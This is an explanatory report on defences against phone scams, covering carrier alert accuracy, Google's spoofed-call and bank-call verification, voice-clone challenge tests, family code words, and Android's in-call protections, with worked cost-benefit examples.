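KT planned to reduce these errors by improving the software and updating its whitelist of legitimate numbers. A whitelist makes sense for debt collection calls, though it gives scammers another reason to spoof the numbers on it. The remaining errors could do more harm as KT shares its alerts with banks, which it began doing with K-Bank in April 2025. A mistaken pop-up briefly annoys the customer, but if the bank responds by blocking withdrawals, the customer may be unable to pay the bill that the call was about.

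### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

When scams are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose a service analyses 1,000,000 calls, of which 1,000 are scams, and catches 90% of the scams. These numbers are assumed, not KT's. The service gives 900 correct alerts. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate calls, it gives 9,990 false alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%.

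| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

To reach the 90% precision that KT seems to claim, this service would have to flag no more than one in 10,000 legitimate calls. Catching all 1,000 scams would barely help, since at a 1% false-alarm rate it would raise precision only from 8% to 9%.

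Checking both the words and the voice could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each check catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls. If their errors are unrelated and the phone warns only when both checks flag a call, 0.01% of legitimate calls would trigger a warning. The service would catch 810 of the 1,000 scams, and about 89% of its warnings would be correct.

If the phone instead warns when either check flags the call, it catches 990 scams but also gives about 19,900 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of its warnings are correct. Adding a voice check can make alerts much more or much less trustworthy, depending on how the designer combines the two checks.

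If the phone warned only when both checks flagged a call, a human scammer with an unfamiliar voice could make the bank call without triggering a warning. He would pass the voice check, so the phone would stay silent even after he demanded the savings. As a compromise, the phone could use the two warning levels, showing "caution" when one check gives strong evidence and "danger" when both do. The checks' errors also won't be completely unrelated, since a bad line can garble the words and distort the voice at the same time.

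### Why South Korea's losses fell

Victims in South Korea lost a record 1.2578 trillion won to phone scams in 2025, 47% more than in 2024, across 23,360 cases. KT launched its alerts in January 2025, and LG Uplus's app had been running since November 2024. Losses might have been even higher without the alerts, so the rise doesn't prove that they failed.

Cases then fell by 50.2%, to 9,333, in January to September 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, and losses fell by 57.5%, to 419.6 billion won, according to 이 (2026), in *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓*. Calculations using official figures for other periods give about 13,900 cases and 691 billion won in losses for the full year to September 2026, which is 44% fewer cases and 48% less money than in the previous twelve months.

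The timing makes it hard to credit the phone alerts with all of this. Cases and losses kept rising until September 2025, although KT and LG Uplus had already offered alerts for months. The decline began in October, two months before alerts were available from all three carriers and on Samsung phones, according to 박 (2026), in *보이스피싱 피해 10개월째 감소…피해액 43%↓*. The government had introduced several other measures at about the same time:

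- In October, it extended the hours for reporting scams from weekdays to around the clock. The share of reports that staff answered rose from about 60% to 98%.
- In November, police and carriers began suspending numbers used in scams within 10 minutes, where it had previously taken two or three days. They had blocked 115,088 numbers by early September 2026.
- Banks, carriers and investigators began sharing information about suspected scams. The government estimates that account freezes and blocked calls based on this information prevented 66.4 billion won in losses by the end of July.

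Police also arrested 38,577 phishing suspects by July 2026 and brought 274 members of scam groups back from abroad. Any of these measures could have reduced losses among people who had no alert app. 이데일리's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 `절반`* (2026) reported that in August police linked the fall to number blocking and a crackdown on devices scammers use to disguise their numbers.

Phone alerts could still have contributed. Scammers first reached their victims by call or text in 94% of cases in the first eight months of 2026, according to *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야* (최, 2026). Comparing the carriers could help estimate the effect, because SK Telecom introduced its alerts about a year after LG Uplus, while the police measures applied to everyone. If losses fell faster among SK Telecom's customers than among LG Uplus's after December 2025, that would be some evidence that the alerts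 helped. The comparison would be imperfect, because SK Telecom customers could already install KT's app and many own Samsung phones.

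## Checking that a known contact is really calling

Google's fake call detection, announced on 2 June 2026, checks whether a call that appears to come from the daughter is being made from her phone. It doesn't analyze the voice or the words. Both phones need the right software, and in several situations the feature gives no result, so the parent still has to know how to check without it.

### How the two phones check a call

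The phones communicate through Rich Communication Services (RCS), a texting standard that sends messages over the internet. End-to-end encryption means that only the two phones can read them. Lynch and colleagues describe the check, which is on by default, in this order:

1. When the daughter calls, her phone silently sends the parent's phone a confirmation that the call comes from her device.
2. When a scammer calls and spoofs her number, no confirmation arrives, because her phone isn't making the call.
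3. The parent's phone detects that the confirmation is missing and queries the daughter's real phone.
4. If her phone replies that it is not making a call, the parent's phone shows a warning and advises hanging up immediately.

Two weeks before the launch, Android Authority's *Someone pretending to be your contact during calls?* (2026) reported finding the text of such a warning in the app's code. The warning reads "This may not be", followed by the contact's name, and has a "Hang up" button.

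The query in step 3 prevents many false alarms. A missing confirmation is weak evidence by itself, because a contact with an iPhone never sends one. If a missing confirmation alone triggered the warning, a parent whose friends mostly use iPhones would get it on most of their calls. A reply from the daughter's phone is much stronger evidence because it contradicts the caller ID.

A better voice clone does not help a scammer defeat this check, because the phone does not analyze the voice. The scammer would have to make the daughter's phone send a false confirmation or stop it from replying.

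Phone networks have their own defence against spoofing, called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's provider signs the call and rates how confident it is that the caller is allowed to use the number. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rating does not establish who is calling, and that the signature is often lost when a call passes through older equipment. Google's check needs no help from carriers because the two phones confirm the call with each other (Android Authority, *Google's got an easy new way to keep you safe*, 2026).

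Google describes only a warning on the screen, without the sound and vibration that Scam Detection adds. A loud alert would be easier to justify here, because the real phone's report that it isn't making the call should be wrong far less often than a judgement about the conversation. But Google's announcement gives no error rate, and false alarms are possible. For example, some carriers let people make calls from a watch or tablet that shares the phone's number, and Google does not explain what happens if the daughter calls from her watch.

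### When the check gives no answer

Google's check works only if both people use Phone by Google on Android 12 or later, with Google's Contacts and Messages apps installed and RCS working. It can't verify a call from a daughter with an iPhone, for example. If half of all phone owners met these requirements and people called each other at random, the check would work on only a quarter of calls. Relatives often buy similar phones, so the share might be higher within families. The rollout began with Pixels, but Google says its phone app is already the default on most Android devices.

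If the daughter's phone is off or has no data connection, it can't reply. Google does not say what happens then, but since the warning depends on a reply, the parent presumably gets no warning. A scammer could exploit this by calling while the daughter is on a flight she has posted about online. The parent's phone could counter this by tracking which contacts normally send confirmations. A missing confirmation is more suspicious when the daughter has sent one with every call for a year than when the contact is a friend with an iPhone. A missing confirmation would still not justify telling the parent to hang up, because a real daughter stranded at the roadside may have enough signal for a call but not for data.

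The check could also fail if the daughter is on the phone to somebody else when the scammer calls. This would happen if her phone reports any call she is on, not only a call to the parent. Google's description does not make clear which it does.

A scammer can avoid the check by calling from a new number and claiming that "my phone broke". According to Google's *Use caller ID & spam protection*, the phone sends a number outside the contact list to Google to check whether it belongs to a business or a known spammer. Google may have no record of a new number. The disadvantage for the scammer is that the daughter's name and photo no longer appear on the screen, and Scam Detection may analyse the call.

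None of Google's pages discusses a compromised phone. If a thief calls from the daughter's unlocked phone, the call comes from her device, so the check would presumably confirm it. The check may also confirm calls placed by malicious software on her phone. These attacks take much more work than spoofing a number, but the check would make them more convincing.

In nearly all these cases, the parent sees nothing unusual, just as they would during a confirmed call. Google mentions no sign that a call has passed the check. A small "confirmed" mark would let the parent tell a verified call from one that the phone could not check, and a real daughter in trouble might get her money sooner. The mark should show only that the call comes from her phone, not that she is the one speaking.

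### Samsung's plan, and a check without the internet

Samsung appears to be working on the same kind of check, though it may never release it. Mehta (2026), in *Samsung's Phone app could start checking if calls from contacts are being spoofed*, found text for a "Caller device check" in unreleased code for One UI 9.5. The check works only for saved contacts and needs an RCS connection. Each check uses up to 48 bytes of data, which is too little to carry one spoken word, and according to the text, contact details and call content are not sent anywhere.

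If it does, what triggers the warning will matter a lot. The code refers to a notification for when the caller's device is "unrecognized". That could mean that the contact's real phone has reported that it isn't making the call, as in Google's version, or only that no confirmation arrived. A warning based only on a missing confirmation would go off on genuine calls from everyone without RCS. Mehta expects the shared standard to let the feature work across brands, which would help families with both Samsung and Pixel phones.

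RCS needs an internet connection on both phones. Rabhi and colleagues built a system called CallShield that doesn't need one, because it sends the proof of identity through the call's audio. The two devices share a secret key in advance. During the call, the parent's device sends a challenge, and the daughter's device uses the key to calculate the answer. The devices hide these messages in the speech as tiny changes that listeners should barely notice. An impostor without the key cannot calculate the answer, however good the voice clone is.

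CallShield's authentication succeeded in more than 99% of tests with clean audio and more than 95% with common distortions. No attacker without the key got through. But the hidden channel carries only 25 bits a second, so authentication took 63 seconds on average, a large part of a call that can be over in three minutes. Families would also need to install the software and exchange keys in advance. A stolen phone would defeat CallShield too, since the key is on it.

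### Questions, code words and calling back

If the phones can't confirm who is calling, the parent can check. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* advises people to hang up, or say they will call right back, and then call the relative on a number they know is right. Anyone uncomfortable with hanging up can first ask a question that only the real person could answer. If people can't reach the relative, the agency suggests calling someone else in the family, even if the caller demanded secrecy.

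A personal question takes seconds and needs no preparation, but a scammer can easily answer a bad one. One of the FTC's examples is "What kind of dog do you have?", and a scammer who found the daughter's voice on social media has probably seen the dog there too. Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* suggests asking for exact details of a shared memory, and warns people not to give the caller any personal information. For example, asking "Is that you, Anna?" gives the scammer a name they may not have known.

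One woman used this well when a caller claimed to be her grandson and acted surprised that she didn't know his name. She replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports her story from focus groups with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the US.

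A family code word is harder for a scammer to research than a pet's name, as long as the family keeps it private. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* recommended one in December 2024. The charity Age UK advises families never to share the word by text or online, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends avoiding birthdays and pet names, using different words with different groups, and practising. Many participants in the focus groups already had code words with their families. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, set up code words with her family after older people she knew received fake emergency calls.

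A scammer may learn a family's code word, a risk that The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* mentions, and a real daughter who has just crashed her car may forget a word the family agreed on two years ago. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to call back, not proof of a scam. LaRubbio and colleagues identify a more basic problem, that people ask for the word only if they already find the call suspicious. An assistant could help most here, because a parent who knows the code word may not think to ask for it while the daughter is crying.

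Calling back is the strongest of these checks. Spoofing does not redirect outgoing calls, so a call to the daughter's saved number should reach her real phone. Calling back also works against the "my phone broke" story, because if the daughter answers the supposedly broken phone, the parent knows the other caller was lying.

Calling back can fail for two technical reasons. The British campaign Friends Against Scams warns that criminals can sometimes keep a line open after the victim hangs up, and recommends calling back from a different phone if possible. This is mainly a danger on landlines. On mobile phones, the malicious apps that LG Uplus tracks can intercept outgoing calls. Far more often, the daughter won't answer, which several people in the focus groups saw as the weakness of this check.

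### Asking the caller to whisper

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed exposing voice clones in suspected fake calls by asking the caller to perform a task that voice-cloning software handles badly. Software then checks whether the caller did the task, whether the result sounds natural and whether the voice stayed the same. The last check stops an impostor from briefly switching off the clone and doing the task in his own voice.

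In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 20 tasks, such as whispering, singing or holding one's nose. They made 18,600 real recordings of 100 people reading sentences normally and while doing the tasks. They then used a voice converter, software that turns one person's speech into another's voice, to make 1.6 million fakes in which each participant impersonated the others. Separate software scored each recording on whether the speaker had done the task, how many words were still intelligible and how natural the speech sounded.

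With ordinary speech, the software could barely distinguish real from fake. When it compared a random fake with a random real recording, it rated the fake as worse 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the ten best tasks, the average was 88.7%. Whispering works well because the vocal cords hardly vibrate, and the voice converter was trained on normal speech. Clapping scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Holding the nose made real speakers sound more degraded than the fakes.

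The researchers also played people a smaller, harder set of recordings, half of which were fake. The table shows some of the results. The software column gives the ranking score just described, while the other two give the listeners' share of correct answers, so the two kinds of figures can't be compared directly.

| What the speaker did | Software's ranking score | Listeners alone | Listeners who saw the software's verdict |
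|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke normally | 56% | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Cupped a hand over the mouth | 97% | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Spoke in a high pitch | 86% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Whispered | 92% | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Said foreign words | 97% | 58.5% | 71.3% |

For a parent without detection software, asking the caller to cup a hand over their mouth looks like the best of these tests. Asking the caller to say foreign words helped software detect the cloned voice but barely helped human listeners.

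Across the best tasks, listeners were right 72.6% of the time on their own and 79.4% after seeing the software's verdict. Letting the software overrule them when it was more confident raised accuracy to 84.5%, but the software alone reached 87.7%. When listeners were wrong and the software was right, they changed their answer only 45.4% of the time, and in the reverse case the software misled them 29.8% of the time. Adding a short reason for the verdict made no significant difference.

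These results are a weak basis for a feature on a family's phones today. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial cloning tools such as ElevenLabs, and tasks go out of date quickly. In their study, six of the nine tasks from the 2023 system no longer worked well against the newer converter. The software that judges the answers is also open to attack. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) fooled the 2023 system by making inaudible changes to the fake audio, then made the system more robust by training it on such attacks.

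The real daughter also has to pass the check. Each task takes about six seconds, and most participants said they were willing to do it, but they were calm and in a paid study. A daughter who has just had an accident may not understand why her father wants her to whisper, and the PITCH system does not yet accommodate people with speech impediments. Without software, the parent would also have to judge the result by ear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 1,768 players of an online listening game correctly identified only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7% in a similar test in 2021. They were about as good at spotting fakes as before. People seem to have become more suspicious of real voices, and a strange task could easily make a real voice sound fake.

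Mittal and colleagues designed their system mainly for call centres, which routinely have to verify strangers. They note that relatives can often protect themselves by calling back or asking personal questions. That seems right, so an assistant on a family phone should not use spoken challenges for now.

### What the assistant should suggest

The background check doesn't inconvenience a real daughter, so the phone should always run it first. If her phone reports that it isn't making the call, the assistant has good evidence of a scam and can advise the parent to hang up. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes a check for bank calls that ends the call automatically. A warning is better when the caller claims to be a daughter, because hanging up on her by mistake could do a lot of harm. The warning should also include a button that calls her saved number, because a parent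 who has just heard their child crying will want to know whether she is safe.

If the background check gives no answer, the assistant should interrupt only when there is another sign of trouble, such as a payment app opening while an unconfirmed caller is on the line. It should ask the user to do one thing at a time, because a frightened person won't work through a list of safety tips. A sensible first suggestion is to ask the caller for the family code word, or for a shared memory if there isn't one. A real daughter can answer in a few seconds without hanging up. A convincing answer is not enough to justify sending money, because a scammer may have done some research.

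The parent should call the daughter's saved number before sending any money. The main drawback is that hanging up to do this may cut off a real daughter whose battery is dying. The assistant could reduce that risk by putting the caller on hold while it dials. If the daughter is the caller, she will usually see a second call coming in from her parent; otherwise, her phone will ring as normal and she can answer it. The hold also keeps a scammer from talking to the parent for a minute. If the call goes to voicemail, the parent has learned little, and the assistant should offer to call another relative whom the family chose in advance.

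Prompts like these could help many people who have never heard of the scam. In a survey of more than 3,000 British adults for Starling Bank (CNN, 2024), 46% did not know voice-cloning scams existed. But 8% said they would send a friend or relative whatever they asked for, even if the call seemed strange. Those people might see the prompt, agree that something was odd, and pay anyway.

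## Verified financial calls: when the phone hangs up by itself

When a call appears to come from a bank, Android can now check with the bank's own app and hang up if the bank isn't calling. Google announced this feature, called verified financial calls, in May 2026. It is useful for people who would ignore a warning, because a frightened customer doesn't have to read or decide anything.

### Two ways to catch a spoofed bank number

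Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes two methods. The first is a live check, which starts when a call comes in from a number that the bank has registered. It runs as follows, according to Google's *AbstractBankCallVerificationService*, a reference page for app developers:

1. Google Play services, which runs in the background on most Android phones, detects the call. It sends the bank's app the caller's number and the last digits of the user's own number.
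2. The app works out whether the bank is calling this customer, for which it may have to query the bank's servers.
3. The app returns a verdict, and Play services ends the call if the verdict is that it isn't legitimate.

The second method needs no query. Many banks have a number they use only to receive customers' calls. If a bank marks this number as inbound-only, the phone ends any incoming call that displays it. Phone networks are already supposed to block such calls but miss some, according to Android Authority's *Google's building a better way for Android to protect more of you* (2026).

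The customer needs Android 11 or later and must be signed in to the bank's official app, so the feature doesn't protect people who bank only in a browser. The bank and carrier must also support it, and it must be available in the country. Because it runs in Play services, it should work with any phone app, whereas Google's check on family calls requires both people to use Phone by Google. After ending a call, the phone shows a "Security & privacy" notification that it has blocked a potentially fraudulent call.

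In the invented bank call, the phone could hang up before the "fraud officer" mentions the card payment. But the scammer can avoid the live check by calling from a number the bank hasn't registered. The bank's name then won't appear on the screen, though enough customers may still believe him.

### Earlier checks inside the bank's app

Monzo, a British bank, built an earlier system in which the customer has to hang up. *Battling Impersonation Scams* (Burner, 2024) describes how the bank linked its telephone system to its app. A customer who doubts a caller opens the app's Privacy & Security section, which shows whether a Monzo employee is on the line. If not, the app advises hanging up at once and offers a way to report the call. Monzo received about 700 reports of suspected fraud a month this way.

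That number can't include customers who never thought to check the status. Monzo's check has the same weakness as a family code word, because people use it only once they are suspicious. Monzo wanted to make the status easier to find during a call.

Revolut's app removes part of that problem. It detects when a customer opens it during a call and shows whether the other person is a Revolut agent. The check comes at the right time, because the "fraud officer" needs the customer to open the app to move the savings. It also covers voice calls made in other apps, so it can still help when the scammer has switched to WhatsApp or used an unregistered number, both of which Android's check would miss. A bank would do well to offer both checks, since the phone can end obvious fake calls and the app can catch some of the rest just before the payment.

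Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, shows a similar alert on its app's home screen, but only after the customer answers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Banking*. Most major British banking apps now have some kind of call checker, according to Credit Strategy's *how to spot a fake bank call in seconds*. Customers whose bank has none can hang up and dial 159, which connects them to their bank.

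### From three banks to 77,000 blocked calls

Google began with Revolut and the Brazilian banks Nubank and Itaú. The feature was working in Spain by mid-June, according to Qué!'s *La nueva función de Android que detecta llamadas falsas de tu banco* (2026). By October Google had added several banks, including Banco do Brasil, which has more than 80 million customers. Brazil had good reason to adopt the feature early, as its banking federation had counted a 195.7% rise in fake bank call-centre scams over 12 months, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Android faz parceria com bancos e lança alerta de falsas ligações bancárias* (2026).

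Google justified the feature with an estimate that social engineering scams and financial fraud cost $980 million a year worldwide. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) attributes the estimate to Europol and says it covers losses from spoofed bank calls in particular. The figure looks low for either category, since Americans alone reported losing nearly that much in 2025 to people posing as businesses, although that total includes texts and emails.

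The first large result comes from the inbound-only method. *BB e Google bloqueiam mais de 77 mil chamadas fraudulentas* (Máximo, 2026) reports that, by Banco do Brasil's count, Android phones blocked more than 77,000 calls displaying the bank's number 4004-0001 in one week. That is roughly one call for every 1,000 customers, and all of the blocked calls had already got past the phone network. The count doesn't show how much money the bank saved, because many of the people called would have ignored the call or hung up.

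Banco do Brasil makes its real calls from a different number, 4003-3001. Since September it has added a digital signature to those calls, which the carrier checks before the phone rings. The screen can then show that the call is from the bank. In tests, customers answered about 30% more of the calls with this label. Labelling real calls complements blocking fakes, because a customer who has learned to distrust the bank's number may also miss a genuine fraud alert.

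### "Can't confirm" is not the same as "not calling"

Google has published two different rules for when the live check ends a call. The phone hangs up if the bank "can't confirm the call is genuine", according to Google's help page, or if the app confirms that the bank is not calling, according to its May announcement. Press accounts mostly follow the announcement. Help Net Security reports that the call ends when the app reports no active call, and TechRepublic reports in *Google Launches New Android Security Features to Fight Scams, Theft* (2026) that it ends when the bank turns out not to be calling. In *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, Pogorelec (2026) writes that the caller "fails verification", which could fit either rule.

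While the app and the bank's servers work, both rules have the same effect. They diverge when something breaks:

| Result of the check | Rule in the help page | Rule in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is calling | Call continues | Call continues |
| The bank is not calling | Call ends | Call ends |
| The app can't determine who is calling | Call ends | Call continues |
| The app doesn't respond in time | Call ends | Call continues |

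Suppose the bank's servers fail for an hour while its fraud team is calling 1,000 customers about stolen cards. Under the help page's rule, the phones cut off all 1,000 calls and then warn the customers that the caller was probably a scammer. The announcement's rule lets the fraud team through, but also any scammer who calls in that hour.

Google's technical documentation supports the announcement. Google's *CallVerificationVerdict* lists separate verdicts that the app can return for a call that is not legitimate and one it could not determine. *CallVerificationEvent* lists the reports that Play services sends back to the app. The only report of an ended call is for a call the app judged not legitimate, and timeouts have a separate report. If phones also hung up after timeouts, Google would probably have defined a report for that too.

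This is strong evidence but not proof, because Google does not state what happens to the call after a timeout or an inconclusive verdict. An older Android interface gives call-screening apps five seconds to respond, and if they don't, the phone rings as usual, according to comments in a copy of Android's source code hosted by e Foundation. The verified financial calls feature probably also lets a call through when the check fails, and the help page is probably loosely worded. Google should correct the page, because banks and customers need to know what will happen to their calls during an outage.

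Monzo chose the stricter rule for customers who are offline, recommending that they not speak to anyone claiming to be from the bank until they can check the app again. This is reasonable as advice because a customer who is expecting the call can ignore the recommendation, but a phone that hangs up automatically takes away that choice.

### How a real bank call could be cut off

The app can also be wrong when it reports that the bank isn't calling. ADO Tech, which sells call verification software, has the bank's call centre report each outgoing call to a server. If the customer has just had a call that the centre didn't report, the software treats it as potential fraud. It would therefore flag a branch manager who rings from a desk phone that is outside the system but displays the bank's main number. The same could happen with an outside firm that calls on the bank's behalf. ADO Tech recommends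 a yellow warning in these cases, which does much less harm than a hang-up if the call is genuine.

Inbound-only numbers should cause fewer errors, since the bank has promised never to call from them. But a forgotten phone system in some branch may still display the number when it calls out, so a bank should search its call records for such systems before marking a number as inbound-only.

Máximo mentions no genuine calls among the 77,000. But customers who missed a real call from the bank might never find out, and would be unlikely to complain, because they get a notification that the phone has protected them from fraud.

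The bank can count these mistakes much more easily than Google can count those made by Scam Detection. The bank knows which customers it called and when, and its app receives a report whenever the app's response causes Android to end a call. By matching the two records, the bank could find nearly every genuine call that its app wrongly rejected. Google has no such records for Scam Detection. Banks that use verified financial calls should publish the count.

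### When is hanging up worth the risk?

The decision depends on how likely the call is to be a scam and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a scam, B the loss that the phone averts by acting on a real scam, and C the cost of acting on a genuine call. Acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. The phone should act when the benefit is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to **p > C / (B + C)**

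If acting on a legitimate call would do as much harm as stopping a scam would prevent, the phone should act when a scam is more likely than not. It should act on much weaker evidence if a mistake would do little harm.

In an invented example, one kind of scam call costs customers $1,500 on average if the phone does nothing. A warning prevents 40% of that loss, or $600, but a false warning costs $5 in worry and wasted time. Hanging up prevents 80%, or $1,200, but hanging up on a genuine caller costs $100.

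A warning is then better than silence if p is above 5/605, or about 0.8%. Hanging up is better than silence if p is above 100/1,300, or 7.7%, but to be the best choice it must also be better than a warning. Compared with a warning, hanging up averts another $600 if the call is a scam and costs another $95 if the call is genuine, so it is better only if p is above 95/695, or 13.7%. Between 7.7% and 13.7%, hanging up is better than silence, but a warning is better than either.

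The answer depends heavily on the cost of a wrong hang-up. Suppose it is $1,000, because some genuine callers are fraud officers trying to stop a theft in progress. The extra cost is then $995, and hanging up beats warning only if p is above 995/1,595, or 62%. The table shows the average net benefit per call, in rounded dollars.

| Probability of a scam | Warning | Hanging up, if a mistake costs $100 | Hanging up, if a mistake costs $1,000 |
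|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | −$87 | −$978 |
| 10% | $56 | $30 | −$780 |
| 50% | $298 | $550 | $100 |
| 90% | $540 | $1,070 | $980 |

When there is a 50% chance that a call is a scam, hanging up is clearly right if a wrong hang-up costs $100 and clearly wrong if it costs $1,000. A company therefore can't choose a sensible threshold for hanging up without knowing that cost, however good its detector is.

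### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each call separately, but people remember false warnings. If they come to ignore half the warnings they used to heed, a warning prevents only $300 in losses. Above 9.5%, hanging up would then be better than warning. This is a stronger argument for sending fewer false warnings than for hanging up more often, because wrong hang-ups also reduce trust, and a customer who keeps losing calls from the bank may delete its app.

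Scammers can also call back. The example therefore assumes that hanging up stops only 80% of losses, but the true share could be much lower. A scammer who gets cut off can ring again a minute later from an unregistered number, apologise for the bad line and carry on. He could also tell the customer that the phone blocks the bank by mistake. The notification helps only if the customer reads it before answering the second call. Android could show a prominent warning on any call from an unknown number in the next hour, explaining that it has just blocked a call from someone posing as the bank.

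Some people will resent a phone that hangs up for them, even when the call is a scam. Unlike C, this cost also arises on scam calls. If it is A dollars on every ended call, hanging up is worthwhile only when p is above (C + A) / (B + C). With A at $20, the threshold for hanging up instead of warning rises from 13.7% to about 16.5%. That is a small change, but a user who cares a lot about making the decision could reasonably set A much higher. Google's help page describes no way to let a rejected call through. A gentler version could silence the ring and show that the bank isn't calling, with a button to answer anyway, though some victims would press it.

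The formula also works with averages, which hide how much more some users lose from a wrong hang-up than others.

### Why a failed check is better evidence than a suspicious conversation

A bank knows whether it is calling a customer, so when its app reports that it isn't, p can be very high. Suppose 1,000 calls display a bank's registered number and 50 of them are spoofed. The app rejects all 50 and wrongly rejects one of the 950 genuine calls. Of the 51 calls that the phone ends, 50 are scams, so p is 98%. That is far above the 62% needed to hang up when a mistake costs $1,000.

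If the app doesn't respond, the phone has almost no new evidence about the call. A server failure affects real and fake calls alike, so p stays at 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This is too low to justify hanging up even if a mistake costs only $100, which is the best reason to reject the rule in Google's help page. The formula still supports a warning, but 19 out of 20 such warnings would be about genuine calls. A quiet note that the phone could not verify the caller would be enough, perhaps with a button to ring the bank.

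Software that judges a conversation rarely gets near 98% precision. The 8% precision in the earlier invented example would justify only a warning. KT's alerts were right between 26% and 90% of the time. If a wrong hang-up costs $100, hanging up would be justified even at 26%. If it costs $1,000, the answer depends on where in that range the true figure lies, which nobody outside KT can tell.

A mistaken hang-up also does less harm with the bank check, which can finish while the phone is still ringing. Content detection needs several minutes of talk, so a mistaken hang-up would interrupt a real conversation, quite possibly an urgent one. The scammer can also rewrite his script until the software no longer detects it, but nothing he says on the phone will change the bank's record of its calls.

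But a failed check doesn't always justify hanging up. When a contact's phone reports that it isn't making the call, Google only shows a warning, although the evidence is similar. If leaving a real daughter stranded counts as a $50,000 harm and the other figures stay the same, hanging up is better than warning only when p is above 98.8%. Google hasn't published an error rate showing that its check is that reliable.

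## Slowing down risky actions during a call

A phone can also let the call continue and slow down the actions the caller is telling the user to take. If the caller is genuine, the user loses some time but not the call, so the phone can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to hang up. Android does this in several ways, all without analysing what anyone says.

### A 30-second wait before the bank app

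Android's in-call protection for financial apps starts only when a user opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with a number outside their contacts, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. Scammers posing as bank staff often talk victims into sharing their screens so that they can see banking details or guide a transfer step by step.

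A warning then fills most of the screen. It says the caller may be posing as someone else and advises the user not to follow the caller's instructions, 9to5Google reports. A big red button ends the call and the screen sharing with one tap. Anyone who wants to continue has to wait 30 seconds.

Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025) announced the first pilot in May 2025, with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. It described the warning but did not mention a wait. By December 2025 the protection covered most major British banks, and Google had started pilots in Brazil and India. The Indian apps include Google Pay, Paytm and Navi, according to *Android's new alert system warns users when "Banking Apps" are opened* (2025). Google then began a US pilot with apps including Cash App and banks including JPMorganChase.

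The protection is on by default in Android 11 and later, so it can help people who have never heard of it. But customers whose bank has not joined get no warning.

### Blocked settings, blank fields and forwarded calls

Android completely blocks some actions during calls with numbers outside the contact list. The user can't turn off Play Protect, which scans the phone for malicious apps, or install an app from outside the official store for the first time. They also can't grant an app accessibility permissions, which a malicious app could use to control the phone and steal banking details. In December 2026 Google added developer options, a menu of technical settings for programmers, to the blocked actions, Sharma reports. When the call ends, Android also prompts the user to stop sharing their screen, since a scammer could otherwise keep watching.

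On Android 15 or later, another protection blanks out login fields and payment screens during screen sharing. Some Android apps already had it, and in October 2026 Google began extending it to Chrome and to web pages shown inside other apps, according to Pogorelec. Blanking these screens makes it harder for the scammer to steal a password or direct the payment, but the customer can still read the details aloud.

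The newest protection deals with call forwarding. Kellen (2026) explains in *Google Brings Powerful Scam Alert Shields to Millions More Android Users* that scammers try to redirect a victim's incoming calls to steal one-time passcodes or take over accounts. A call from the bank's real fraud team about a suspicious transfer could also reach the scammer. Android will stop apps from turning on forwarding in the background. If the user types a forwarding code on the dial pad, the phone will show a warning before the code takes effect. Google scheduled both measures for early December 2026, on Pixels and some other phones.

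The forwarding warning could work even on a customer who trusts the caller. Most people don't know what a forwarding code does, so a scammer posing as a fraud officer can claim that it secures the line. The assistant can use the warning to explain what the code really does.

### Which demands the phone interrupts

None of these measures would stop the transfer in the invented bank call. The customer opens the bank app and types the new account number without sharing the screen, so the 30-second warning never appears. Android has more chances to intervene if the scammer asks for something else. The table assumes he is calling from an unsaved number and that the phone has all the protections.

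| What the "fraud officer" asks for | What these protections do |
|---|---|
| Share the screen and open the bank app | Show a warning and impose a 30-second wait |
| Log in to the bank's website while sharing the screen | Hide the login fields from the scammer |
| Install a "security app" from a link | Block it, if this is the first such installation |
| Turn off Play Protect or give an app accessibility permissions | Block the change |
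| Dial a call-forwarding code | Show a warning before it takes effect |
| Move the savings without sharing the screen | Nothing |
| Read a passcode or card number aloud | Nothing |
| Hand cash to a courier | Nothing |
| Make the transfer on a computer | Nothing |

Scammers also gather information before asking the victim to do anything with the phone. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) found that many callers in Social Security scams ask roughly how much the victim has in checking and savings accounts. In refund scams, callers ask about the victim's phone or computer before telling them to install remote desktop software, which lets someone else control the device. Only content detection could help with these spoken questions.

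There are also simple ways around the blocks. A scammer could tell the customer to hang up, change the setting and wait for another call. He could also ask the customer to save his number as "Bank fraud team". Google does not say whether the protections still apply if the number is added to the customer's contacts during the call.

The daughter call does not trigger the three-condition check, because her number is already a contact and the parent can open a payment app and send the money without sharing the screen.

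### Why a pause might work against urgency

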